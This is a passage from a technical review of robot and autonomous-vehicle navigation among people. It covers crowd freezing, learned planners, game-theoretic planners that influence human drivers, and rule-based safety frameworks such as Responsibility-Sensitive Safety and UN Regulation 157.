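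Later laboratory studies support Trautman and Krause's claim about prediction more than their claim about cooperation. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) put a self-balancing robot among people in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 m. They gave the same controller either a neural predictor trained on recorded crowds or the assumption that everyone keeps their present velocity. With three cooperative users, the neural predictor had an average error of 0.26 m when it drew 20 sample forecasts, against 0.39 m for constant velocity. But the robot did not keep a safer distance or arrive sooner. The better forecasts also did not improve navigation when a user walked straight ahead without regard for collisions, or when a user suddenly turned back. With only 10 or 20 trials per predictor in each condition, the study could have missed a small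 benefit.

A larger study, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), tested cooperation more directly with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants carried blocks across a small room to build towers while a robot drove between the same tables. Each pair did this five times, and the robot used a different method in each trial. It ignored the people, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would move at constant velocity, predicted their motion with a neural network, or used a planner that expects people to share the work of avoiding collisions.

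The average distance between predicted and actual positions, the standard measure of prediction error, did not reliably indicate how well the robot navigated or what people thought of it. The planner that expected cooperation did no better than the simpler ones, because participants often did not cooperate in return. When the robot moved more efficiently, it often made people less efficient and less comfortable. The tests involved two busy people in a small room rather than a dense crowd, so the results do not refute the argument about freezing. But they are a reason for caution in warehouses and hospitals, where people also have work to do and may expect the robot to wait.

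### Avoiding the freeze without relying on cooperation

Other researchers tried to keep robots out of situations in which they would freeze. Fan, Cheng and colleagues, in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, also tried to keep robots from losing track of where they are, since a crowd that blocks a robot's path can also block its sensors. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, concentrated on predicting these situations. Their program identifies the pedestrians approaching the robot, predicts where they will be a short time later, and draws a region around those positions. If the robot is heading into the region, the program turns it by the smallest angle that avoids the region or takes it behind the nearest person.

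In simulations where a pedestrian walked up to the robot from 3 m away and stopped in front of it, the robot froze every time with three earlier methods and never with Frozone. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, it reached the goal in 60% of attempts with Frozone and 40% with the dynamic window approach. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues concede that Frozone cannot completely prevent freezing unless people cooperate. Above 1 person per square metre, their system switches to a separate learned policy.

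In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot follows people who are moving in a useful direction, so it can use the room that others make for them. This depends on someone going roughly the right way. The method reduced freezing in tests on recorded and synthetic crowds, and its developers have run it in a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka.

### Reinforcement learning and the simulated pedestrian

Much recent work trains the robot by reinforcement learning in a simulated crowd, so what the robot learns about cooperation depends on how the simulated people behave. Many simulators use optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a rule under which every agent does its share of the avoiding. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in such a simulation, a robot that doesn't try to avoid anyone is safer than one that follows the rule, because everyone else gets out of its way. A robot trained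 there could therefore learn to drive at people instead of avoiding them.

Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, give an example of how misleading this can be. A leading reinforcement learning planner had no collisions in its developers' own simulator. Trautman and Patel then deleted one pedestrian from a recorded crowd and had the planner travel in that person's place. In 17% of 181 runs it came within 0.21 m of someone, closer than any two people in the recording came to each other. A faster version of the interacting model, with no interaction strength to tune by hand, came that close in 5% of runs, and the dynamic window approach in 24%. But people in a recording cannot respond to the robot, and they had already made room for the deleted pedestrian, so the test probably favours a planner that relies on gaps opening. Trautman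 and Patel stress that they had not yet tried their method on a real robot.

Developers can remove the incentive to drive aggressively by making simulated people ignore the robot. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) simulates 20 people who avoid each other but cannot see the robot. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports the same kind of test with 30 pedestrians who never respond to the robot. Its planner reached the goal in 88% of runs and collided in the other 12%. This was the best result among the methods compared, but a 12% collision rate is still far too high for a robot among real people.

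Such results are difficult to compare. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities or test the robot at densities beyond those it was trained on. "Dense" can also mean very different things. Twenty people in the diffusion study's 12 by 12 m area is 0.14 per square metre, a quarter of the density at which the reactive planner in the cafeteria stopped moving.

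### Pedestrians who differ in how they respond

Real crowds contain both people who make room and people who don't. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, tested what happens when a planner meets a different mix from the one it expects. They simulated 20 pedestrians, again in a 12 by 12 m area. Each either reacted to the robot or avoided only other pedestrians. They ran five sets of 1,250 simulations: one where everyone reacted to the robot, one where no one did, one where a random half did, one where the two types gathered in different areas, and one where people switched type as they walked.

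Their own method, reactivity-conditioned residual adaptation (RCRA), starts with a cautious policy trained among people who never react to the robot. The team froze this policy's parameters θ₀ and trained a small set of changes Δθ among people who always react. While driving, the robot uses θ₀ + κΔθ, where κ = 0 gives the cautious policy and κ = 1 gives the one that relies on cooperation. A neural network uses each person's recent movement to estimate how likely they are to be reacting to the robot. The value of κ is a weighted average of these estimates, with the most weight on people who are close and straight ahead. One unyielding person in the robot's path can therefore make it cautious even if everyone else gives way.

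The table compares RCRA with the cautious policy, with a policy of the same design trained only among people who react, and with BRNE, a cooperative planner that Trautman helped to develop:

| Planner | Success, no one reacts | Success, half react | Success, everyone reacts | Path length, everyone reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRNE | 23.0% | 43.4% | 86.8% | 17.8 m |
| Policy trained among people who react | 59.5% | 82.4% | 99.2% | 10.7 m |
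| Cautious policy | 97.2% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 16.2 m |
| RCRA | 95.5% | 96.1% | 99.3% | 11.0 m |

When no one reacted, the planners that counted on cooperation often collided, BRNE in 76% of runs and the policy trained among people who react in 40%. This strongly supports the worst-case side's objection, at least in simulation. The cautious policy's assumption led it to take longer paths, but it hardly ever froze. At 0.14 people per square metre, there was usually a way round, so the experiment barely tests the kind of crowd that Trautman and Krause had in mind.

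When everyone reacted, RCRA achieved most of the reduction in path length, and across all five conditions its paths were 16.7% shorter on average than the cautious policy's. But it collided more often, in 4.0% of runs on average against 1.6%, possibly because its estimates of who was reacting were right only 85% of the time, and 77% when people kept switching. If it wrongly judges that someone is reacting, the robot heads towards a person who will not move, whereas the opposite mistake leads to a detour.

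Santjoko and colleagues also tried the method on a real wheeled robot, with two simulated pedestrians who reacted and one who did not. RCRA succeeded in all 30 trials, compared with 23 of 30 for the policy trained among people who react. But the team told the robot which pedestrians would react, and left for future work a test in which a real robot must work this out itself as it drives.

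## Planning on how the other driver will respond

Trautman declined to build a robot that plans on how people will respond to its chosen path. Other researchers built such planners for cars, because a driver joining a busy motorway often needs a gap that does not exist yet. If the cars in the lane are 30 m apart and the merging car needs 40 m, it may have to wait at the end of the ramp for as long as the traffic lasts. But if one driver slows by 2 m/s for five seconds, the missing 10 m opens up. Turning across oncoming traffic without a green arrow often depends on the same kind of adjustment. A planner that treats others' motion as independent of its own misses these manoeuvres for the same reason it freezes in a crowd.

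Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that forecasting others and staying out of their way makes automated cars defensive and hard for others to understand. A car affects other drivers whether or not its designers model the effect, so the researchers included that effect in the car's planning. In a lane-change example from a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merges behind a human driver if it treats them as a moving obstacle, but ahead if it anticipates that they will brake.

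### Optimising through the response

The method is a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a plan, and the follower sees it and chooses the best response. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, writes the driver's response and the car's plan as two nested problems:

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = argmax_{u_R} R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

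Here x is the current state, u_R and u_H are the controls of the car and the driver over the next few moments, and R_R and R_H are their total rewards over that time. In the earlier notation, μ(b|s,a) still depends on the car's action in this model, but it puts all the probability on a single response.

The car has no direct access to R_H, so Sadigh used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing, to estimate it from demonstrations in a driving simulator. The algorithm fitted weights for features such as speed, lane position and distance to other cars, assuming that an action becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls.

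To improve its plan, the car follows the gradient of its own reward:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan, and the second is what the car gains by changing the driver's behaviour. Because the driver's reward has zero slope at the best response, one can compute how that response shifts with the plan:

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

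The car carries out the first step of the plan and then computes a new one. This approach assumes that the driver can foresee the car's plan over a short horizon and does not try to influence the car in return. Sadigh accepted that the model would work badly against an adversary but expected it to be good enough for everyday driving.

Ten licensed drivers tested the method in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental conditions, the car also earned reward for making the human driver slow down, move left or right, or go first at an intersection. It slowed drivers by merging in front of them, and moved them left or right by blocking the other two lanes. In simulation, it got the human to go first by backing up slightly, a signal nobody had programmed. All three effects were statistically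 significant (p < 0.001), although the drivers did not respond exactly as the model predicted.

The study is good evidence that a car can influence drivers in a simulator, but it involved only one human driver at a time and did not test whether relying on that influence is safe. In later experiments where the car probed whether drivers were paying attention, Sadigh found that a reward trading off safety against progress sometimes brought the car dangerously close to the human's and even caused collisions. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the method is more efficient than treating people as moving obstacles, while describing that older approach as "physically safe".

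### Solving for an equilibrium instead

Sadigh considered modelling the encounter as a full game between equals but rejected this for three reasons. The game was too hard to compute, people do not seem to solve games in everyday tasks, and a game can have several equilibria with no way to tell which one the players will choose. Other researchers have made the computation much easier. In a general-sum game, each player has a separate cost, and these costs need not be opposed as they are in the game behind the Isaacs equation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone.

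*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner et al., 2019) presents an algorithm that starts from a guess at everyone's strategies and simulates the resulting motion. Near that motion, it approximates the physics as linear and each player's cost as quadratic, which gives a simpler game with an equilibrium that a computer can find quickly. It then moves all the strategies a small step towards this equilibrium and repeats the process until the motion stops changing.

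The algorithm's computation per iteration grows with the cube of the number of players times the cube of the number of state variables, so doubling both multiplies it by 64. By contrast, the grids used for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grow exponentially with the number of state variables. On a laptop, the algorithm solved a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, 14 state variables in all, in under a quarter of a second.

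The algorithm is fast, but it may not converge, and the solution it finds depends on the initial guess. *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) describes the solutions of such methods as local equilibria, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues caution that this is not always true, because the approximation leaves out some of the ways players' controls affect one another's costs. In their hallway example, the algorithm also treats coming too close to someone only as a cost, which it can trade against reaching the goal.

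### A merge in invented numbers

Suppose an automated car at the end of a ramp can merge ahead of a human driver or wait and merge behind. The driver can brake or keep speed. Each cell gives the car's payoff, followed by the driver's payoff according to the car's learned model:

| | Driver brakes | Driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges ahead | 10, −2 | −1,000, −3 |
| Car waits | 4, −1 | 5, 0 |

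If the car merges and the driver keeps speed, they collide. The driver's payoff in that case is only −3 because it reflects how the driver decides, not the harm from the crash. Many drivers would expect the other car to back off at the last moment.

According to the model, the driver will brake if the car merges (−2 is better than −3) and keep speed if it waits (0 is better than −1). The car expects 10 from merging and 5 from waiting, so it merges. A worst-case planner would wait, because the worst outcome is −1,000 for merging and 4 for waiting. If the model is right, planning on the driver's response doubles the car's payoff without an accident.

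But suppose this driver is in a hurry and dislikes braking more than the model assumes, so the −2 should be −3.5. The driver now keeps speed, and the same plan leads to a collision. Because one number was off by 1.5, the car scores 1,010 less than predicted. Waiting would have scored 5 with either driver.

An equilibrium planner could crash even with the original, correct payoffs. In that table, it is an equilibrium for the car to merge while the driver brakes, and also for the car to wait while the driver keeps speed. If the car acts on the first and the driver on the second, they collide. The leader-follower model avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the car leads, but the driver may not assume the same. As discussed later, a car can try to detect who is leading during the encounter.

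Planning for a range of drivers would be more prudent. If a fraction p of drivers keep speed when the car merges, the expected payoff of merging is 10 − 1,010p, which exceeds 5 only if p is below about 0.5%. The engineers would have to know how often drivers in this situation respond in this rare way, to within a fraction of a percentage point. Sadigh's planner used only the most probable response, and Sadigh's thesis lists a probabilistic model as an important next step.

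### How the optimiser exploits errors

Errors in a response model are especially dangerous because the car uses that model to choose its plan. The planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, so it is more likely to pick a plan if the model overestimates how readily others will give way to it. The formula for the driver's response makes this worse. The predicted response tends to be largest where ∂²R_H/∂u_H² is close to zero, so the driver barely prefers one action to another. There, a small error in the learned reward can make the prediction very different from what the driver really does. Average performance can still improve, because most drivers do brake. But a safety certificate would have to cover the drivers who don't, and the optimiser favours plans that fail badly with them.

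Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, worked out how much error in the learned reward it takes to cause a crash. They assumed the driver's true total reward always lies within δ of the learned one, and searched for the most damaging actions such a driver might choose. They proved this is the same as searching all actions whose learned reward is within 2δ of the best. In the merge table, keeping speed scores 1 less than braking, so any δ above 0.5 allows the collision. In their simulations, the car's plan failed at a δ of 0.11 for a lane change and 0.025 for an intersection.

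Sadigh asked a person to choose between trajectories 100 times to find a realistic δ, and arrived at 0.1 with a stated confidence level of 0.74. The lane change would just pass at that value, but the intersection plan could tolerate only a quarter of that error. The analysis may be somewhat pessimistic because it holds the car's plan fixed over the horizon, and a car that replans might escape. But people's stated preferences may not match how they drive.

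### Influence with a way out

The actions within 2δ of the best response form a control bound that changes with the car's plan. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) uses a similar bound, taken from a neural predictor, in a worst-case game where the robot must reach a target without entering a failure state. The predictor takes the robot's plan as an input and gives several possible human responses with their probabilities. The simulated adversary may take any action in the range covered by the reasonably likely responses. In the merge example, the car would merge ahead only if the predictor gave a very low probability to the other driver keeping speed, or if the car could still back out in time.

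They called the method SLIDE and tested it in a simulation with two arms, one standing in for a human, reaching for two mugs and two bottles. The simulated human switched to the other kind of object on seeing which kind the robot wanted. The game had 39 dimensions, 15 of them describing the robot's beliefs about the human, so the team solved it approximately by reinforcement learning, building on ISAACS. They compared SLIDE with an arm with no safety control, a hand-tuned safety rule (the safe set algorithm), a fully worst-case game, and a game whose predictions ignored the robot's plan. Each method had 1,000 trials:

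| Method | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Safe set algorithm | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case game | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predictions ignoring the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 27% faster than the worst-case game, and the difference in their collision rates is small enough to be due to chance. SLIDE's collision rate was 1.8% against a human who never changed target, because it backed off when its attempt to influence the human failed. The rate rose to 3.8% against a human who always went for the object the robot seemed to want. Pandya and colleagues explain that such behaviour can fall outside the predicted bound.

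The results show that a robot can use influence without becoming much less safe, but they do not guarantee safety. Even the worst-case version collided in 1.4% of trials, and no real person took part. Knowing the robot's plan shrank the control bound by over 40% when the human was not changing target, but by only 5–8% around the moments when the human did. Much of the reduction therefore came from predicting the human better when the robot was not visibly influencing them.

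### A worst case close to the prediction

*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) keeps the order of moves from the leader-follower game but replaces the reward-seeking follower with an adversary. The robot commits to a plan, and the simulated human picks the response that is worst for the robot. To keep the robot from planning for absurd behaviour, the designer can limit the squared distance between that response and a predicted human trajectory to λ. With λ = 0, the robot plans only for the predicted trajectory, while a large λ approaches the full worst case.

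The method, MCLQ, first solves a linear-quadratic approximation of the game to get a reasonable plan. It then tries random changes to the human's actions, mostly keeping those that raise the robot's cost, and random changes to the robot's plan, mostly keeping those that lower it. The occasional exceptions help it escape poor local solutions.

Christie and Losey compared MCLQ with two linear-quadratic methods, including the one by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, and with an exact solution where they could compute one. In simulated driving, the exact solution took over an hour to compute. MCLQ ran fastest and came closest to the exact solution's cost. In a simpler simulation with up to ten people, raising λ reduced collisions but lengthened the robot's path. Collisions tended to be rarest when the assumed model of the human matched the real one.

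They then had 24 people walk around a room collecting Lego bricks for a tower while a small drone circled the same space. Each person spent five minutes with MCLQ and five with the method by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. The drone came within 0.5 m of people significantly less often with MCLQ, without completing fewer circuits, and people rated it as safer. (The paper calls its test statistics F values, but its p-values only fit if they are t values. If they really were F values, the difference in close approaches would still be significant, but the difference in perceived safety would not.)

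This is stronger evidence than a simulation, although the comparison was with a planner rather than a worst-case safety filter. Under MCLQ's theory, its plan gets closer to the optimum with enough sampling, but the theory doesn't bound the probability of a collision. Someone also still has to choose λ. In the merge example, the car waits if λ includes the possibility that the other driver keeps speed, and the collision with the hurried driver returns if λ excludes it.

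### Steering people

Even if a car could influence other drivers safely, people might object to it doing so. A car that plans on others' responses treats them partly as things to be moved. It gains most from cautious drivers, because they are the ones who brake. In *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya (2025) compares robots' influence on people with that of social media recommender systems, which have sometimes led people into polarisation and unsafe behaviour. Pandya calls for great care as robots become common.

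All driving influences other people, as the usual reply points out. Even a car that always waits encourages others to go first. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of an ordinary lane change, in which a car nudges into the next lane and the cars there slow down. It presents influence as a way to make outcomes safer. But this does not justify rewarding a car for the influence itself, as the 2016 experiments did, or for saving its passengers a few seconds by making other people worse off.

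A fleet also repeats the same nudge thousands of times, so drivers can learn from it. If they discover that automated cars always back off when challenged, keeping speed will seem less risky, and the −3 in the merge table will move towards zero. Braking will then no longer be the driver's best response. The way out makes SLIDE's influence safer, but it may also teach drivers to ignore that influence. Evidence discussed later addresses whether drivers treat real robotaxis this way.

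Traffic law settles part of the ethical question by assigning priority. A car is entitled to edge forward to take its turn at a junction, but not to make a driver with priority brake, however reliably that driver gives way.

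## Holding others to rules: duties, fault and stopping in time

Traffic law lets each driver expect certain behaviour from everyone else, and engineers can build those expectations into a safety certificate. They then promise that the car will never cause a crash, though it may still be in one that someone else causes. At the invented crossing, they would assume that nobody steps out when the car is too close to stop.

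Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed this idea at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, and called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They begin with a car on a motorway, surrounded by other cars. The car cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, whatever it does, and a car that had to avoid such positions could not drive in ordinary traffic.

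Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that test mileage cannot prove a car safe. American drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they assume that the public will want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, for a reason close to Lucas's. A simulator that perfectly reproduces people's responses to one driving policy may still be wrong about a new policy that makes the car do something odd and confuses them.

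### From duty of care to formulas

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five informal rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when others don't give it. They should take care where they can't see well, and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

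In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) compares these rules to contracts. Each road user has to keep them and may assume that everyone else will too. The engineers therefore have to prove both that the car avoids collisions if others behave responsibly and that the car itself behaves responsibly, so that others can rely on it.

For each traffic situation, RSS pairs a condition that the car can check immediately with a "proper response", a manoeuvre that avoids a crash if the car begins it while the condition holds. When one car follows another, the condition is a minimum gap:

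d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Here v is the rear car's speed and w the front car's, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is its greatest acceleration, b is the least braking it will apply, and c is the front car's greatest braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts if it accelerates the whole time, which is the worst case. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

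Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The gap must be 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, or about 2.8 seconds of travel.

The proof assumes that b is smaller than c. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole journey by induction. Before any collision, the gap must become unsafe. From that moment, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it may not set off until the gap is safe.

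### How much the promise depends on the bound

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap rises to 61.5 m. A car certified for 8 would follow at 56.5 m, and if it did only what its duty required, it would hit the front car at 6.3 m/s. Braking at just under 4.4 m/s² instead of 4 would avoid the crash. The fifth rule would require the car to brake harder if it could, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will stop in time.

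Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know how hard the car in front can brake. Raising c covers more cases but makes the rear car drive more cautiously. With no limit on c, the gap is 81.5 m, and the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They therefore want regulators to set these values. Reaction time matters even more in this example. Hasuo cites the same accelerations with a reaction time of 0.3 s, which would reduce the gap from 56.5 m to 34.1 m.

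The duties themselves reduce the safe gap far more than any of these adjustments. If the other car had no duties, it could turn round and drive straight at the rear car at 20 m/s. The rear car needs up to 81.5 m and 6.5 s to stop, and the other car would cover 130 m in that time, so the safe gap would be 211.5 m instead of 56.5 m.

Duties also help when cars drive side by side. The worst-case filter described earlier could make a car swerve because its neighbour was slightly off-centre in its lane. RSS ignores small sideways wobbles and assumes that a driver who drifts too close will stop drifting.

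### Several cars, and drivers who break the rules

In worst-case games, separate guarantees against two opponents may not hold against both at once. RSS avoids this on ordinary multi-lane roads because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose duties that don't conflict. Each neighbouring car limits what the automated car may do, and the automated car must stay within the strictest limit. They considered requiring a front car to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind, but this could contradict its duty to brake for the car ahead. At merges and junctions, where routes with different shapes overlap, duties to different cars can still conflict, so RSS needs further definitions based on right of way.

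When another driver breaks the rules, the car must take evasive action if it can do so without neglecting its duties to anyone else. It plans this action using a deliberately naive forecast, in which the offender keeps its present acceleration or, if it is braking, slows to a stop. If the offender suddenly swerves further, which the forecast does not cover, the car may still avoid a crash, but RSS does not guarantee it.

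### When each agent takes half of the avoidance

Robots in a crowd have no lanes or right of way, so their designers need a different kind of duty. Jur van den Berg, Stephen Guy, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha proposed one, called ORCA, in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011). Each of two agents does half of the avoiding. Many of the crowd simulators described earlier use this rule.

For agents A and B, the program works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within a chosen time τ. If their present relative velocity is one of these, u is the smallest change that would make it safe. A must then choose a new velocity v such that

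(v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

where v_A is its present velocity and n is the direction that leads out of the unsafe set. B makes the opposite half of the change. Each neighbour rules out some of A's velocities, and A picks the permitted one closest to the velocity it wanted. If everyone does this, nobody collides within τ, and they don't need to communicate. In a tightly packed crowd there may be no permitted velocity left, so A picks the least bad one and the guarantee is lost.

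Suppose a robot and a person are 6 m apart and heading almost straight at each other at 1 m/s each. They will meet in 3 s, and their centres must then be 0.6 m apart sideways to avoid a collision. This requires 0.2 m/s of sideways movement between them, so each should move sideways at 0.1 m/s. If the person doesn't move aside and the robot keeps to 0.1 m/s, their centres will be only 0.3 m apart and they will collide.

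In practice the robot keeps recomputing, and each time it detects that the person has not moved aside, it takes on half of the avoidance still missing. With ten updates a second, it is soon doing almost all of the avoiding and the shortfall becomes negligible, but with one update a second it ends up 7.5 cm short. The proof therefore does not hold for a person who never yields, but that person may still be safe if the robot has enough time and space.

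### Passive safety and machine-checked proofs

Passive safety requires only that the robot be at rest if contact happens. It is one way to redefine failure when a determined walker can always reach a parked car. The 14 m in the earlier example of a car and a walker is a passive-safety distance. The general formula adds the robot's stopping distance to the distance the other agent can cover in that time:

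v²/(2b) + Vv/b

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking and V the other agent's greatest speed. Other people have no duties under this guarantee, although they must not exceed V.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved such guarantees with KeYmaera, a program for building and checking mathematical proofs. They modelled both the robot's control decisions and its continuous motion between them, and let obstacles move in any way up to a known top speed. The bounds are symbols rather than numbers, so one proof covers every choice of speed or braking. The proofs also allow for sensor and motor errors. Since a robot that never moves would be safe, they also proved that their robot could reach waypoints and get through intersections.

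A passively safe robot can still stop where others can't avoid hitting it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves others enough room to stop. Suppose a cyclist rides at 6 m/s towards the car from the earlier example, which is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². Passive safety requires a gap of 22 m. If the cyclist needs 1 s to react and brakes at 3 m/s², they need another 12 m to stop, so passive friendly safety requires 34 m. This guarantee relies on the cyclist braking, so it again places a duty on the other party.

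Another version, passive orientation safety, limits the robot's responsibility to the directions its sensors cover, so the robot is not to blame if someone runs into it from behind. All these proofs are about a model, and Mitsch and colleagues stress that formal verification can't show whether the model is realistic. They suggest monitors that check this while the robot runs. A 2023 case study, *Slow Down, Move Over*, applies formal verification to RSS as well.

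### What standards count as foreseeable

Someone using these methods still has to decide what behaviour to expect of others. In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard containing a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian near the road to jump out at any moment. The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE (2022) cautions that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

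According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the group behind the standard has since published a guide to applying it and an amendment that adds scenarios and types of road user. Its eight active voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. Companies that could be liable for crashes therefore have a large say in what they must foresee.

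Some government rules are more specific. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. These systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". If the car in front brakes as hard as it can, the system must avoid hitting it, unless that car has just cut in too close. This is stricter than RSS, which lets designers assume a lower limit on how hard the car in front brakes.

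Regulation 157 sets a minimum gap of 26.7 m at 60 km/h. At that speed, RSS would require 25.0 m with the values that Hasuo cites, but 43.9 m with a reaction time of 1 s. For a slower car cutting in, the regulation sets a formula based on a delay of 0.35 s and braking at 6 m/s². If the speed difference is 10 m/s, the system must avoid hitting any such car that enters the lane more than 11.8 m ahead, provided the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s. The system may also make an approaching driver brake for a lane change if traffic requires it, but generally at no more than 3 m/s².

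Two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver partly determine which crashes count as preventable. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) reconstructed 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in, and replaced the human driver with each model in turn. One model braked later than the human in 27 cases and crashed in three of them. The other never crashed but braked earlier than the human in 28 cases, which Olleja and colleagues consider possibly overcautious.

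Every human in the sample had avoided a crash, so the test could not show how often the models would succeed where people fail. But if regulators relied on the slower model, they might excuse an automated car for a crash that an ordinary driver had avoided. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) adds that the models' results depend on how engineers simplify real traffic into test scenarios.

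In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical limits on performance. Instead, manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is not unreasonable, and monitor their cars after release.

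A companion regulation, No. 185, is still pending under the agreement by which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It will be considered adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object (United Nations, 2026).

The wording leaves open what it means to cause a collision. The engineering association SAE proposed an answer in *ADS: Clarification on crash causation* (2026). Manufacturers would investigate the root causes of any collision during approval testing, and after release the assessment would consider the law where the collision happened. Britain proposed guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), on the rule against unreasonably disrupting traffic. The guidance would clarify that an automated car may join from a slip road even if others have to adjust their speed.

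### Local rules and predictable breaches

Duties differ from place to place. Even Regulation 157 leaves the following distance above 60 km/h to national law. China is preparing its own, more detailed requirements to add to the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Defenders of RSS can reply that its proof holds for any values of a, b, c and ρ, as long as b is below c, so applying it in a new country only requires changing those values.

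This works for following distances but less well where the duty itself is different, for example where another road user has priority. It also works less well if local drivers routinely move into a gap of 56.5 m, because the automated car will have to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that standards of care change over time and that courts gradually settle them.

People also break rules in predictable ways, so a guarantee that assumes perfect obedience is of little use. But regulators can require cars to anticipate common violations. Regulation 157 applies only on roads closed to pedestrians, yet it requires a car travelling at 60 km/h or less to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. If the car's sensors detect no vehicle behind it before a lane change, it must assume that one just out of range is approaching at 30 km/h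 over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

This answers the objection well, but it makes relying on duties less simple. The regulators must now estimate how people behave, and their estimates can go out of date. A runner already exceeds the 5 km/h limit. Each violation the regulators add also makes the car more cautious, until it is close to planning for the worst case.

### Blameless crashes

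At the invented crossing, collisions became 15 times as frequent once people learned that the car always stops. If everyone who was hit stepped out within the car's stopping distance, the car was never at fault and the rule-based certificate is still valid.

Hasuo considers zero accidents unrealistic as long as other drivers may break the rules, but argues that RSS is still useful for deciding who is liable. Manufacturers could then predict their legal exposure, which may make them more willing to deploy automated cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that there would be no accidents if everyone followed RSS. This result becomes more relevant as more vehicles are automated, but pedestrians and cyclists will still be people, who may not follow the rules.

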